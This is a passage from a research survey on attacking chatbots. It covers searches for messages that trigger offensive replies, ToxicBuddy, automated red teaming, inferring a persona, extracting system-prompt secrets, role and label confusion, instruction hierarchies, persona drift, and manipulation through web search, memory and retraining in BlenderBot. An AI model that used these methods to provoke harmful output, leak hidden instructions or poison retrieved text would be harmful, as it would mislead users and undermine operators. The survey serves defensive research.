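$$\max_x \sum_y p(y \mid h, x)\, r(y) \quad \text{such that} \quad r(x) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \log p_{\text{LM}}(x \mid h) \ge c$$

The sum is the probability of an offensive reply. The first condition keeps the message inoffensive, and the second keeps it fluent by requiring a language model to give it a high enough probability. Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because DialoGPT's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ messages of just five tokens. Every published method simplifies the problem, and several drop the condition that the message be inoffensive.

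### Searching for a chosen reply

One simplification is to pick the reply in advance. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, wrote 200 hostile or unhelpful sentences, expanded them to 1,000, and looked for messages that would make a chatbot produce them. Their chatbots were recurrent encoder-decoder models, trained on Ubuntu support chats, telephone conversations or film subtitles. For a target reply *y* of *m* tokens and a message *x* of *n* tokens, the search minimises

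$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the second term rewards fluent messages. This is a white-box attack, which uses the gradient to shortlist 100 words for each position in turn and sweeps through the message until nothing improves. Unlike the word substitutions that lengthen replies, the result need not resemble any original message.

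Under greedy decoding, the search made the Ubuntu and telephone models produce none of the 1,000 sentences, and the subtitle model, whose training data contained many hostile lines, produce at most 6.6%. He and Glass then used a looser criterion, which counted a sentence as a success if it was at least as probable per token as the average human reply. For the models with attention, fluent messages met this criterion for 49.2% of the targets on Ubuntu, 19.6% on telephone conversations and 60.8% on subtitles. When every token had to reach the threshold, the figures fell to 10.2%, 0% and 9.8%.

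A hostile sentence could count as a success even if the model was very unlikely to generate it, so a user might never see it. The Ubuntu model had a perplexity of about 51 on human replies, so a five-token sentence could pass with a probability of 51⁻⁵, or about one in 345 million. Any particular human reply of the same length is about as improbable, because there are so many possible replies. The successes show that the model gave these hostile sentences probabilities no lower than those of ordinary ones.

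It also shows a limit of cleaning the training data. More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets that passed the stricter test appeared nowhere in that data, even as part of a longer sentence. He and Glass trace one death threat partly to users' talk of killing processes (stopping programs). The material behind the threat was mostly harmless, and nothing in the model's training had penalized unwanted output.

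In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) manipulated a chatbot without using its weights. They trained a second network to take a desired reply and write a message that would produce it. DialoGPT's backward model also predicts messages from replies, but only to rank the replies. The second network first learned from 160,000 tweets and the replies that a Twitter-trained chatbot gave to them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to how closely the chatbot's actual reply resembled the desired one, measured by comparing their average word vectors.

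For targets of 7 to 10 words taken from real tweets, the average similarity was 0.566 with the message that the tweet had originally answered, 0.588 with a single message from the network, and 0.726 with the best of 200 messages from the network. Most of the gain therefore came from having 200 attempts. Liu and colleagues did not test the network with 200 attempts before its reinforcement learning for comparison.

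Average word vectors are also a poor guide to meaning. One reply scored 0.952 although it opened with "i'm not", which the target did not contain. All the targets were ordinary sentences, so the experiment shows that the method gives some control over what a chatbot says, but not that it can make the chatbot abusive.

### Triggers that fit the conversation

An attacker who will accept any offensive reply doesn't need a target sentence. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022), Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues had two copies of the small DialoGPT hold 100 ten-turn conversations. One copy attacked the other in the third turn. Half the conversations started from neutral Wikipedia topics and half from Reddit.

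They built on UAT, one of the older attacks that Li and colleagues compared with DGSlow. The version used here searches for a six-token string that makes offensive text more likely when placed before any input. The string is gibberish, and an operator could easily detect it because its perplexity under GPT-2 was around 10 million, compared with 39 for DialoGPT's normal conversation. Adding a fluency term to the search only reduced the perplexity to about 10,000.

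Mehrabi and colleagues instead used UAT to find single trigger tokens and had DialoGPT write a message from each token and the conversation history. One odd token hardly affects a message's fluency, and the history keeps the message on topic. The messages had a perplexity of about 160. The attacker generates ten candidate messages and chooses one based on the average score of three offensiveness classifiers. The table shows three ways of choosing, with average scores from Google's Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 1.

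| Candidate chosen | Score of the message | Score of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most offensive | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Least offensive of those above the classifiers' threshold | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Least offensive | 0.10 | 0.11 |

"Imperceptible" in the title therefore refers to fluency. The most effective version sends messages that score above 0.5 on average, Mehrabi and colleagues' threshold for offensive text, so a filter on the user's message would catch many of them. Only the last version is designed to keep the message inoffensive, and it was the least effective. Its highest-scoring reply reached 0.64, so it still worked at least once.

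Human raters judged that about 20% of the replies to the most effective version of the attack were offensive, close to Perspective's figure. They also rated its messages as more fluent and relevant than UAT's. But they did not rate replies to the least offensive messages, so their ratings cover only a version that a message filter could often stop.

### Masking the tokens responsible

Mehrabi and colleagues also proposed a defence that starts from the reply. Suppose the chatbot is about to call someone an idiot. A classifier called Toxic-bert flags the reply, and an attribution method finds the token that contributed most to the flag, "idiot". A second attribution method finds the token in the user's message that contributed most to the chatbot producing "idiot". The defence hides that token from the chatbot, which generates a new reply for Toxic-bert to check. If the new reply is still offensive,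 the defence hides another token.

Masking tokens removed every offensive reply, according to Toxic-bert, and one masked token was enough for most of the attacks. But the procedure repeats until Toxic-bert no longer classifies the reply as offensive, so this result was nearly guaranteed. A test on GPT-2 with 100,000 text prompts is more informative. One round of masking reduced the number of offensive continuations by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but only by 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to a third classifier. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to Toxic-bert, the classifier used in the procedure.

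The attribution step seems useful. Hiding the attacker's trigger token, which a real defender wouldn't know, prevented 75% of the offensive replies to the most offensive messages but none of the offensive replies to the least offensive messages. Other words that DialoGPT had written around the trigger presumably caused the latter. The defence also cut offensive replies by 70% when people wrote the attacks, which succeeded 10% of the time without it.

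Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail if no single token makes the reply offensive. BlenderBot's friendly agreement with hateful comments is one such case. Masking can also remove the word that the user's question was about. Even so, raters who compared 27 conversations per defence found the new replies more relevant than those of a defence that changes the subject.

### BlenderBot as its own attacker

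Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, used BlenderBot to write both sides of the conversation. They left its weights alone and trained a few extra vectors, placed before the conversation, to steer it while it wrote the user's message. They then removed the vectors and let the ordinary BlenderBot reply, so any fault in the reply was BlenderBot's own. In the version that comes closest to the search problem above, reinforcement learning maximises

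$$R(x) = r(y) - \text{KL}(x) - w\, r(x)$$

Here *r* is a safety classifier's score, *y* is the reply, and KL is a penalty for messages that the unsteered BlenderBot would be unlikely to write. The last term penalises unsafe messages. Yu and Sagae had both the classifier and people judge the results. The classifier columns give the classifier's average probability that a text is unsafe, in percent, and the human columns give the percentage of texts that people judged unsafe.

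| Messages from | Replies, classifier | Replies, human | Messages, classifier | Messages, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | 22.41 | 9.21 | 23.64 | 16.45 |
| Search without the last term | 32.63 | 22.37 | 49.30 | 23.68 |
| Search with the last term | 30.57 | 26.32 | 39.48 | 17.11 |

People found a larger increase in unsafe replies than the classifier measured, so the search did more than exploit the classifier's mistakes. The human percentages are consistent with a sample of 152 replies, of which 14 were unsafe with ordinary BlenderBot's messages and 40 with the full search. That increase is too large to be chance, but the two searches differ by only six replies.

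The share of unsafe messages hardly rose. About 26 of the messages in the full search were unsafe, so even if each of them drew an unsafe reply, at least 14 unsafe replies followed safe messages. This is the clearest evidence from human evaluation that a search can find inoffensive messages that trigger offensive replies. However, the three preceding utterances may have helped trigger the unsafe replies, because they came from conversations in which people were trying to provoke a chatbot.

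Yu and Sagae applied the same method to contradictions, replacing the safety classifier with a contradiction classifier. On conversations not used to train the search, the classifier's average probability of a contradiction rose only from 18.24% to 19.55%. When they trained the search on the test conversations, people found contradictions in 28.14% of the replies, up from 12.56%. The method could help a developer test particular conversations, but it didn't learn how to provoke contradictions in general.

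Longer training increased the rewards in both tasks but made the messages repetitive and less coherent. Yu and Sagae therefore stopped training when the messages' perplexity moved too far from BlenderBot's normal level.

### How often ordinary messages do it

These searches don't measure how often people might run into the problem by accident. In the largest measurement, *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) sampled a million posts from 4chan's politics board and a million from four Reddit forums. Each post was sent, without any history, to the smallest BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, a similar chatbot with over 700 million parameters that ParlAI had fine-tuned on Twitter. Perspective scored the posts and the replies, with 0.5 as the threshold for offensive.

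This sorts the pairs into four categories, depending on whether the post, the reply, both or neither was offensive. The table gives the percentage of all pairs in which only the reply was offensive. The last two columns, calculated from the four categories, show how often each kind of post received an offensive reply.

| Posts from | Chatbot | Only the reply offensive (%) | After inoffensive posts (%) | After offensive posts (%) |
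|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, politics | BlenderBot | 5.21 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| | TwitterBot | 2.68 | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| Reddit, funny | BlenderBot | 0.52 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| | TwitterBot | 1.03 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| Reddit, movies | BlenderBot | 0.45 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| | TwitterBot | 0.84 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Reddit, politics | BlenderBot | 0.97 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| | TwitterBot | 1.46 | 1.7 | 13.1 |
| Reddit, world news | BlenderBot | 0.68 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
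| | TwitterBot | 1.20 | 1.4 | 10.9 |

Si and colleagues point out that, on the 4chan posts, BlenderBot gave more offensive replies to inoffensive posts than to offensive ones (5.21% of all pairs against 3.17%). This is because there were about two and a half times as many inoffensive posts. Offensive posts were still more likely than inoffensive ones to get an offensive reply, for both chatbots and all five forums. Even so, blocking every post that Perspective flagged would have left 62% of BlenderBot's offensive replies to 4chan posts in place.

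The inoffensive 4chan posts that drew offensive replies from BlenderBot were often questions, and many were about race, gender or politics. Some were too vague to have a clear topic.

Perspective's mistakes make the exact rates uncertain. When three of the authors labelled 950 posts and replies, they disagreed with 47% of Perspective's "offensive" labels, and Perspective missed 36% of the texts they considered offensive. It flagged a reply saying that something "just makes you look silly" and missed one claiming not to know a single successful black person. Both labels must be right for a pair to belong in the "only the reply" category, and some of the posts labelled inoffensive were probably offensive. On the Reddit forums, where the category makes up about 1% of pairs, labelling errors could account for much of it.

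### ToxicBuddy

Si and colleagues then automated the search for such messages. Their attack, ToxicBuddy, is a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on the inoffensive 4chan posts that had drawn offensive replies, to write new messages of the same kind. Building the training set requires replies from a chatbot, but it doesn't have to be the one that ToxicBuddy later attacks.

It worked well against TwitterBot. Of 3,000 messages, 23.47% were inoffensive and drew an offensive reply, nearly nine times the rate for the original posts. Limiting training to the most productive groups of posts raised the rate to 37.67% but made the messages more alike. For the small BlenderBot, the rate was only 2.70% with a version trained on that chatbot's own replies, about half the rate for the original posts. Si and colleagues suggest that BlenderBot is very sensitive to small changes in its input.

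They also sent the messages built from TwitterBot's replies to three chatbots that were not used in the training. Each figure is the percentage of message-reply pairs in which only the reply was offensive.

| Chatbot | ToxicBuddy | Best variant | Human-written provocations | Ordinary small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (360M) | 3.27 | 4.03 | 2.01 | 0.71 |
| BlenderBot (2.7B) | 6.67 | 10.57 | 3.50 | 0.71 |
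| DialoGPT (medium) | 8.27 | 10.70 | 1.69 | 0.00 |

The attack transfers to all three chatbots, which replied offensively to its messages far more often than to small talk. The comparison with human-written provocations is less fair, because people often wrote offensive messages and the measure excludes any pair whose message is offensive, even if the reply is too. Si and colleagues did not send the original 4chan posts to these three chatbots, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned GPT-2 does better than reusing posts that had worked on TwitterBot.

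The researchers used Perspective both to select ToxicBuddy's training posts and to score the attack, so ToxicBuddy may partly have learned to draw replies that Perspective wrongly flags. Some of the published successes are mild, such as BlenderBot describing 4chan's politics board as the place where "all the crazies are". A second safety classifier flagged nearly as many of BlenderBot's replies as Perspective did, but fewer than half as many of DialoGPT's. The researchers also labelled some of these replies themselves, but they give only pooled results, which don't show how many of the 10% a person would call offensive.

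### Automated red teaming

A developer can run the same search to find faults before releasing a model, a practice called red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this for a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. One copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers.

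Gopher generated 500,000 different questions when prompted with only the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone. These questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%), though only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive. By comparison, 36% of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset were offensive. People who try to break a chatbot tend to start by provoking it, so they can miss faults that ordinary questions expose.

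Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies to over 40%, but by then 78% of the questions contained the same word. One reliable trick may be enough for an attacker, but a developer wants to find many different faults. To control the trade-off between offensive replies and varied questions, Perez and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from the questions it wrote before reinforcement learning. The 40% figure also needs some caution, because the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final score.

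The flagged replies can also help developers fix the chatbot. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could delete before training the next version. They also found other faults by replacing the offensiveness classifier with a different check. The chatbot copied at least 13 consecutive words from its training data 1,709 times when answering the 500,000 questions. When it was asked about phone numbers, 3,206 of its 100,000 replies included one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people or organisations.

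Developers and testing institutes still use this approach in 2025 and 2026, but the rates from 2022 are not a reliable guide to current assistants. Training on human approval, which DialoGPT and BlenderBot 1 lacked, seems to make a difference. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), people tried to get harmful replies from models of three sizes. This became harder as model size increased for models with such training, while other kinds showed no such trend.

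A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than one that finds a fault, because it suggests a low risk only for the kinds of message that the attacking model wrote. Perez and colleagues consider the faults a classifier misses worse than its false alarms, because people can check the replies it flags but may never check those it wrongly passes.

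## Persona descriptions and speaker labels as a weak point

ToxicBuddy and similar attacks change only the user's message. A persona comes earlier in the context, and developers use it to give a chatbot a stable character. The model processes it as more text before the reply, so it only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens. The sentence "i have two dogs" makes "yes, two" a more probable answer to a question about pets, but it doesn't rule out other answers, and no part of the program compares the finished reply with the persona. In one chat that Tang and colleagues published, PersonaGPT twice gives its age as 95, although its persona is 100 years old. They found that PersonaGPT has trouble with exact numbers, and that both it and a fine-tuned DialoGPT seem to have trouble telling sentences like "I hate apples" from "I like apples".

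The other speaker's words can also outweigh the persona. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, fine-tuned BlenderBot on conversations from a fantasy game in which every speaker plays a character. In one example, the model plays a guest talking to a thief but says it is the thief and has come to steal. Where it named its character, "thief" had a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23. Human judges found such mix-ups in 6.45% of the model's messages and 35.1% of its conversations, compared with 1.34% of messages by people.

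BlenderBot's 128-token limit doesn't explain these mistakes. When Shuster and colleagues extended it to 1,024 tokens, enough for every conversation in full, the chatbot still made them in 7.35% of messages. A classifier that they trained only to recognise speakers picked the right character out of 427 in 89.3% of cases, so the context contained the necessary information. The chatbot had not learned to use it reliably from training on likely replies. The best of their changes to training, architecture and decoding reduced the mistakes by nearly 65%, to a little over 2% of messages.

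### Learning which questions reveal a persona

Tang and colleagues built PersonaGPT for the reverse problem of inferring an unknown persona from a conversation. They wanted to test whether chatbots stay in character, and they suggest the method could also help confirm a person's identity. Besides PersonaGPT, their system has an identifier, which estimates the persona from the conversation so far, and a questioner, which selects the next question.

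The identifier turns the conversation and every candidate persona sentence into vectors. Training brings the conversation closer to sentences that belong to the speaker's persona than to sentences that don't. For a conversation *τ*, a true sentence *P*⁺ and a false one *P*⁻, the authentication loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; C + d(\tau, P^+) - d(\tau, P^-)\big) - \log p(\tau)$$

where *d* is the distance between two vectors and *C* is a margin. If *C* is 1, the true sentence is at distance 0.6 and the false one at 1.2, the first term is 0.4. It reaches zero once the false sentence is at least 1 farther away than the true one. The second term penalises improbable conversations, which discourages nonsensical questions.

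Tang and colleagues offer a proof that an estimator with zero loss converges to the true probability of a conversation given a persona. The proof requires the neighbourhood around each persona to shrink as the sample of conversations grows. But they define its size as the largest distance between any two sampled conversations, which cannot decrease as the sample grows. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

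At each turn the questioner chooses one of 11 topics: family, pets, work, travel, age and gender, hobbies, music, food, films, politics or marital status. PersonaGPT turns the topic into a question that suits the conversation, so "talk about traveling" may become "where are you from?" The questioner learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total reward to expect after each choice:

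$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t) + \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

Here *s* combines the identifier's vector for the conversation with the turn number, *a* is the topic, and the reward *r* is the negative of the authentication loss. Because the formula includes later turns, the questioner can learn to ask a question that only helps when followed up. It first learned to imitate the choices people had made when questioning PersonaGPT, then trained on 3,846 simulated eight-turn conversations. This second stage took 22 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

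Tang and colleagues tested it on PersonaGPT with 129 personas that were not in the training set, each three to five sentences long. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of other questioners.

| Questioner | First guess correct | Correct among first five guesses | Share of persona found in five guesses | Share found in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, no persona | 57.4 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 67.4 |
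| PersonaGPT, random persona | 69.8 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Random topics | 72.9 | 42.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 |
| People | 68.6 | 56.0 | 63.0 | – |
| Learned questioner | 83.7 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 80.9 |

The learned questioner had a modest lead over random topics, with 14 more of the 129 personas identified on the first guess. Random topics worked better than using PersonaGPT as the questioner because the subject kept changing, whereas two copies of PersonaGPT often stayed on one or two topics, usually from the questioner's own persona. People did best over five guesses, but they chose from only 20 candidate sentences, while the identifier supposedly searched a pool of 6,735.

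A control experiment casts doubt on that last figure. When the chatbot had no persona or a random one, the first guess was still correct 17.1% of the time, and ten guesses found 40.6% of the target persona. Ten blind guesses from 6,735 sentences would find about 0.15% of it. The control results are all close to what blind guessing from about 25 sentences would give. Tang and colleagues may have used a short list in this test and perhaps in the main one, which would make the task much easier than they describe. The conversations still helped a great deal, since the first guess was correct 86.0% of the time in the same experiment when the chatbot had its proper persona.

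### Recovering private information

Tang and colleagues don't present their method as an attack on a chatbot's private text. The misuse they warn about is an application that builds rapport with people in order to collect their personal information. But the same method could, by inference, recover text that a developer gave the chatbot privately. The information that a conversation carries about the persona is

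$$I(P;\tau) = H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid P)$$

where *P* is the persona and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is zero only if conversations are equally likely under every persona, in which case the persona has no effect. Any persona that influences the replies therefore leaves some trace in them.

The method is limited as an attack because it picks from known sentences. It could detect that a chatbot's persona includes a pet turtle, but it could not recover an unknown password. It also assumes that the chatbot isn't trying to hide anything, though most personas of the time contained nothing worth hiding.

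A chatbot may also expose personal details about the people who talk to it. Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, fine-tuned DialoGPT on PersonaChat and took the vector that its last layer computed at the end of each message. They used a small network to predict, from this vector alone, which of 4,332 persona sentences described the speaker. Its predictions were right 37.59% of the time, compared with 0.72% for always guessing the most common sentence.

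This is called a black-box attack because it doesn't require the model's weights. It does require the internal vectors, which the operator sees and an eavesdropper might, but an ordinary user never does. The test covered only messages that annotators had matched to a persona sentence, about a fifth of the total. Some of the successful predictions just repeat the message, such as predicting "I am a vegan" from "I am a vegan". The vectors may reveal little that the text doesn't, but an operator who stores them instead of the text shouldn't assume that they are anonymous.

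Li, Song and Fan also trained the chatbot to make its vectors less informative. This cut the attack's accuracy to 0.53% and raised the chatbot's perplexity from 14.8 to 19.7, though other measures of reply quality hardly changed. The protection was weaker when the attacker only had to choose among eight broad categories, such as pets, food or jobs. Accuracy on that task fell from 72.37% to 30.26%, still above the 22.67% from always guessing the most common category.

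### How a persona changes the rate of harmful replies

Anyone who can write or edit the persona can change how often the chatbot gives harmful replies. *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems* (Sheng, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested the smallest BlenderBot and a DialoGPT fine-tuned on PersonaChat with 17 short personas, one at a time, such as "I am a woman" or "I am a middle class person". Four automatic tests each checked the replies for a different problem. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed each test, with the lowest and highest results among the 17 personas.

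| A reply passes if it | BlenderBot, no persona | BlenderBot, with persona | DialoGPT, no persona | DialoGPT, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is not offensive | 92.7 | 80.8–96.2 | 88.9 | 92.5–96.5 |
| does not react positively to an insult against a group | 75.4 | 75.3–87.6 | 68.9 | 70.6–75.7 |
| does not react negatively to the claim that a group can do a certain job | 69.3 | 75.4–89.2 | 91.7 | 91.6–94.8 |
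| does not assume the gender of an unnamed worker | 35.9 | 87.3–97.7 | 60.2 | 80.7–93.1 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that personas generally reduce harm. For BlenderBot, about three quarters of the average improvement comes from the last test, which a reply fails if it contains "he" or "she". Asked about a chef's name, BlenderBot without a persona replied "I don't know his name". With a persona, it said that it didn't know the chef and wasn't a good cook. The persona gave it something else to talk about, but this is little evidence about whether personas reduce insults. On the first test, 13 of the 17 personas made BlenderBot more offensive than it was without one.

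The lowest score there, 80.8%, was for "I am a Black person". Sheng and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the classifier, which may flag a sentence like "I have many black friends" even when the speaker is Black. The second and third tests use sentiment as a stand-in for agreement, and in a preliminary check it matched human labels about 85% of the time. DialoGPT's improvement may also come partly from its fine-tuning, because every training conversation began with a persona, which made a context without one unfamiliar.

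A larger study, *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), found no general benefit from personas. It tested 162 of them on BlenderBot, ChatGPT and the open assistants Alpaca and Vicuna. Averaged over the four models, 94.45% of replies were not offensive with a persona, compared with 93.72% without. After highly offensive prompts, however, personas lowered that share from 87.63% to 83.09%. ChatGPT's results varied most from one persona to another, and Vicuna's least. Neither study used personas written to cause harm, so the results don't show how much a hostile author could lower the rates.

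### Who wrote a line

A model computes the same probabilities from the same tokens, whoever wrote them. In DialoGPT and PersonaGPT, only the order of the turns indicates who is speaking. PersonaGPT has special tokens, but they label the personas, not the messages. Current assistants label the messages, but nothing in a label lets the model verify who wrote the message.

Studies often assume that nobody has altered the earlier turns. DGSlow, for example, changes only the current message. The assumption fits a service that keeps the conversation on its own servers. In other services, the user's software supplies the history, as in Microsoft's sample code for DialoGPT, and the operator can't detect a false reply in it without keeping a separate record. Tests that leave the history unchanged may therefore understate what a user of such a service could do.

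Researchers use the same property in ordinary experiments. Li, Song and Fan wrote the first four turns of their example chats, including the chatbot's, and the chatbot continued from there. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested current models on conversations that already contained a request to a software tool, attributed to the assistant, and the tool's output.

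Even when the labels are correct, a model may rely on other clues. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal vectors represent text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and found that writing style mattered more than the tags around the text. Someone who can't change the tags can still imitate a style. According to *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), a model that seems to separate system and user text may instead have learned a shortcut, such as treating whatever comes near the start as system text. Changing the numbers that encode each token's position to distinguish the two roles more clearly made the separation more reliable.

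### Training models to rank instructions

Developers now try to teach models which source to follow when instructions conflict. Under an instruction hierarchy, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank text from tools, including any instructions hidden in retrieved pages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as the authority it gets from how much the system's designer trusts its source.

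The results of this training vary widely between models. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters on conflicting instructions, such as two that required different styles for field names. Among replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions, most from each Qwen model followed a later instruction over a policy at the start of the system message. Qwen3-14B without step-by-step reasoning followed the policy only 6.07% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank instructions, followed the policy in most conflicts.

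The system label was sometimes less effective than a plain description of the source. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or write a file, Laddha and colleagues also sent the same policy as a user message with a line of text naming its source. The policy still came first, but every model followed it more often in this form than in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Users might not notice when two instructions conflicted, since at most 2.92% of replies in such cases mentioned the conflict or hedged.

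*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found no common pattern among eight models: some favoured the system message, others favoured the user, and for some the channel made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, though its internal vectors already indicated which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those vectors raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0% in a test of four conflicts. Both studies used mostly low-stakes instructions about format and procedure, so models may behave differently when safety is at issue.

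More varied training examples seem to help. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked conflicts in which two instructions pursue different goals. Adding such examples improved the ranking of instructions on tasks absent from the training data, with little effect on ordinary performance.

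### Hidden instructions in current assistants

An assistant's system message now serves the same purpose as a persona did in PersonaGPT, but it often contains instructions that a company wants to keep private. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats unauthorised disclosure of these instructions as a failure to prioritise instructions correctly, because the model puts the user's request above the order to keep them secret.

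Such failures are common. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a 16-character secret in the system message and told them to protect it. An AI agent, working with a human researcher, obtained the secret from 296 of them (82%). A model counted as leaking if it disclosed the secret once, after any number of attempts, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a single question will work. But a single disclosure is enough to compromise a password. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system messages and to enforce critical rules with ordinary software outside the model.

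*Just Ask* (2026), a study of automated extraction, concludes that current technology can't keep prompts secret. Refusing direct requests may not be enough. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) examines how a secret word in a model's instructions can influence its ordinary writing, a weakness that Tang and colleagues' questioner exploits.

### Persona drift in long conversations

A system message can also lose its influence without any attack, as the model gradually moves away from its assigned character. Researchers call this persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

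One proposed cause, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews, is that attention to the instructions declines as the conversation grows. Attention weights must add up to one, so if all tokens had equal scores, a persona of *m* tokens would receive a share of

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

when *n* other tokens are present. A 50-token persona would get 20% of the attention in a context of 250 tokens and 1% in a context of 5,000. Real scores aren't equal, and a model can learn to give the persona more weight, so this shows only why a longer conversation makes the task harder.

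How far a model drifts from its persona also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several domains and tracked how far the model's internal vectors moved away from its usual assistant character. They moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but much further in philosophical discussions about AI and in therapy-like conversations with emotionally troubled users, so a test that covers only coding would miss most of the drift.

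*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the model the same questions about its persona before every turn and comparing the answers with those it gave at the start. The questions are sent in a separate request, so they don't become part of the conversation. Unlike Tang and colleagues' questioner, this method requires knowing the persona in advance.

Drifting away from a persona can make a model safer. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models expressed their personas less faithfully as dialogues grew longer and became more like the same models without a persona. Their safety also moved towards the level without a persona, which was higher in these tests.

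## Manipulation through search results, memory and learning from users

DialoGPT, PersonaGPT and the first BlenderBot received only what the developer and the user gave them, and their weights didn't change after release. Later versions of BlenderBot added sources of text, and each addition let more people supply text to the model. BlenderBot 2 (2021) added web pages and notes from earlier conversations. With BlenderBot 3 (2022), Meta (formerly Facebook) also planned to retrain the model on what its users said.

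### Where outside text enters BlenderBot 2 and 3

BlenderBot 2 builds on the 2.7B version of its predecessor. According to *There is no rose without a thorn* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, 2022), a separate network first writes a search query based on the conversation. The query goes to Bing and to a long-term memory, where a summariser has stored notes on earlier turns. The encoder processes each web page and note separately, and the decoder attends to all of them, along with the conversation, while generating the reply. Web search reduced invented facts from 9.1% to 3.0%.

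BlenderBot 3 has more steps, which Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, set out in this order:

1. The model decides from the last message whether to search the web and whether to consult its memory.
2. For a web search, it writes a query, the search engine Mojeek returns documents, and the model extracts a passage from them.
3. For a memory search, it picks one stored note.
4. If it needs neither, it picks out a relevant name or noun from the conversation.
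5. It generates the reply from the conversation and whatever the earlier steps produced.

It also summarises turns for its memory, so "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" becomes "I have a black cat." The same transformer carries out every step except the web search, and a control code in the context indicates the current step. A user's message can therefore affect what the chatbot looks up, remembers and says.

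The second step gives people who write web pages more influence than they might seem to have. Shuster and colleagues trained the model to copy the passage word for word from the documents so that it would not make up facts. This helps when the page is right, but it also teaches the model to repeat a page's errors.

| Text | Who can write it | Whose replies it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | The user | That user's |
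| Memory | The user, through the summaries | That user's, later on |
| Web page | Anyone whose page the search engine returns | Those of anyone whose question leads to the page |
| Conversations kept for training | Any user | Everyone's, after the next retraining |

Memory is the least useful of these to an attacker, because users mostly affect their own conversations. But it can make other errors last longer. If BlenderBot 2 repeats a false claim from a web page and the summariser stores it, the chatbot may repeat the claim even after someone has corrected the page.

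### Documented weaknesses of BlenderBot 2

Lee and colleagues talked to BlenderBot 2 and sorted its faults into eight kinds. They give examples but no counts, so their study doesn't show how often these faults occur.

Several of the faults involve web search. When asked which club the footballer Lionel Messi currently played for, BlenderBot 2 wrote a sensible query but found an article that assumed he would move to Inter Miami, which was untrue at the time. The system does not check whether the pages it finds are accurate. A safety classifier examines the reply, but only for bias and sensitive topics, so it does not stop a politely worded falsehood.

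Lee and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent pages, relying on Wikipedia, or comparing several sites. These measures would help with outdated information, but the first two could also help an attacker, who can easily publish a new page or edit a Wikipedia article. Comparing sites is more promising because the attacker would have to control several of them.

BlenderBot 2 was also an unreliable target, because it often failed to use what it found. For example, it searched for the real name of the gamer Faker and found pages with the right answer, but left the name out of its reply. It also seldom searched on the first turn, which Lee and colleagues attribute to training conversations that open with small talk. An attacker couldn't direct it to a chosen page just by sending a link, because it couldn't open links. It treated them as ordinary text and based its search query on any words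 in the address.

One reply demeaned people of certain nationalities. The chatbot hadn't searched the web before writing it, so Lee and colleagues blame the training data. They report that one of the new datasets, which crowdworkers wrote to teach the model to use its memory, still contained hate speech. They think the safety classifier would stop offensive text from a web page, but they did not test this by giving the chatbot such a page.

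### Tay

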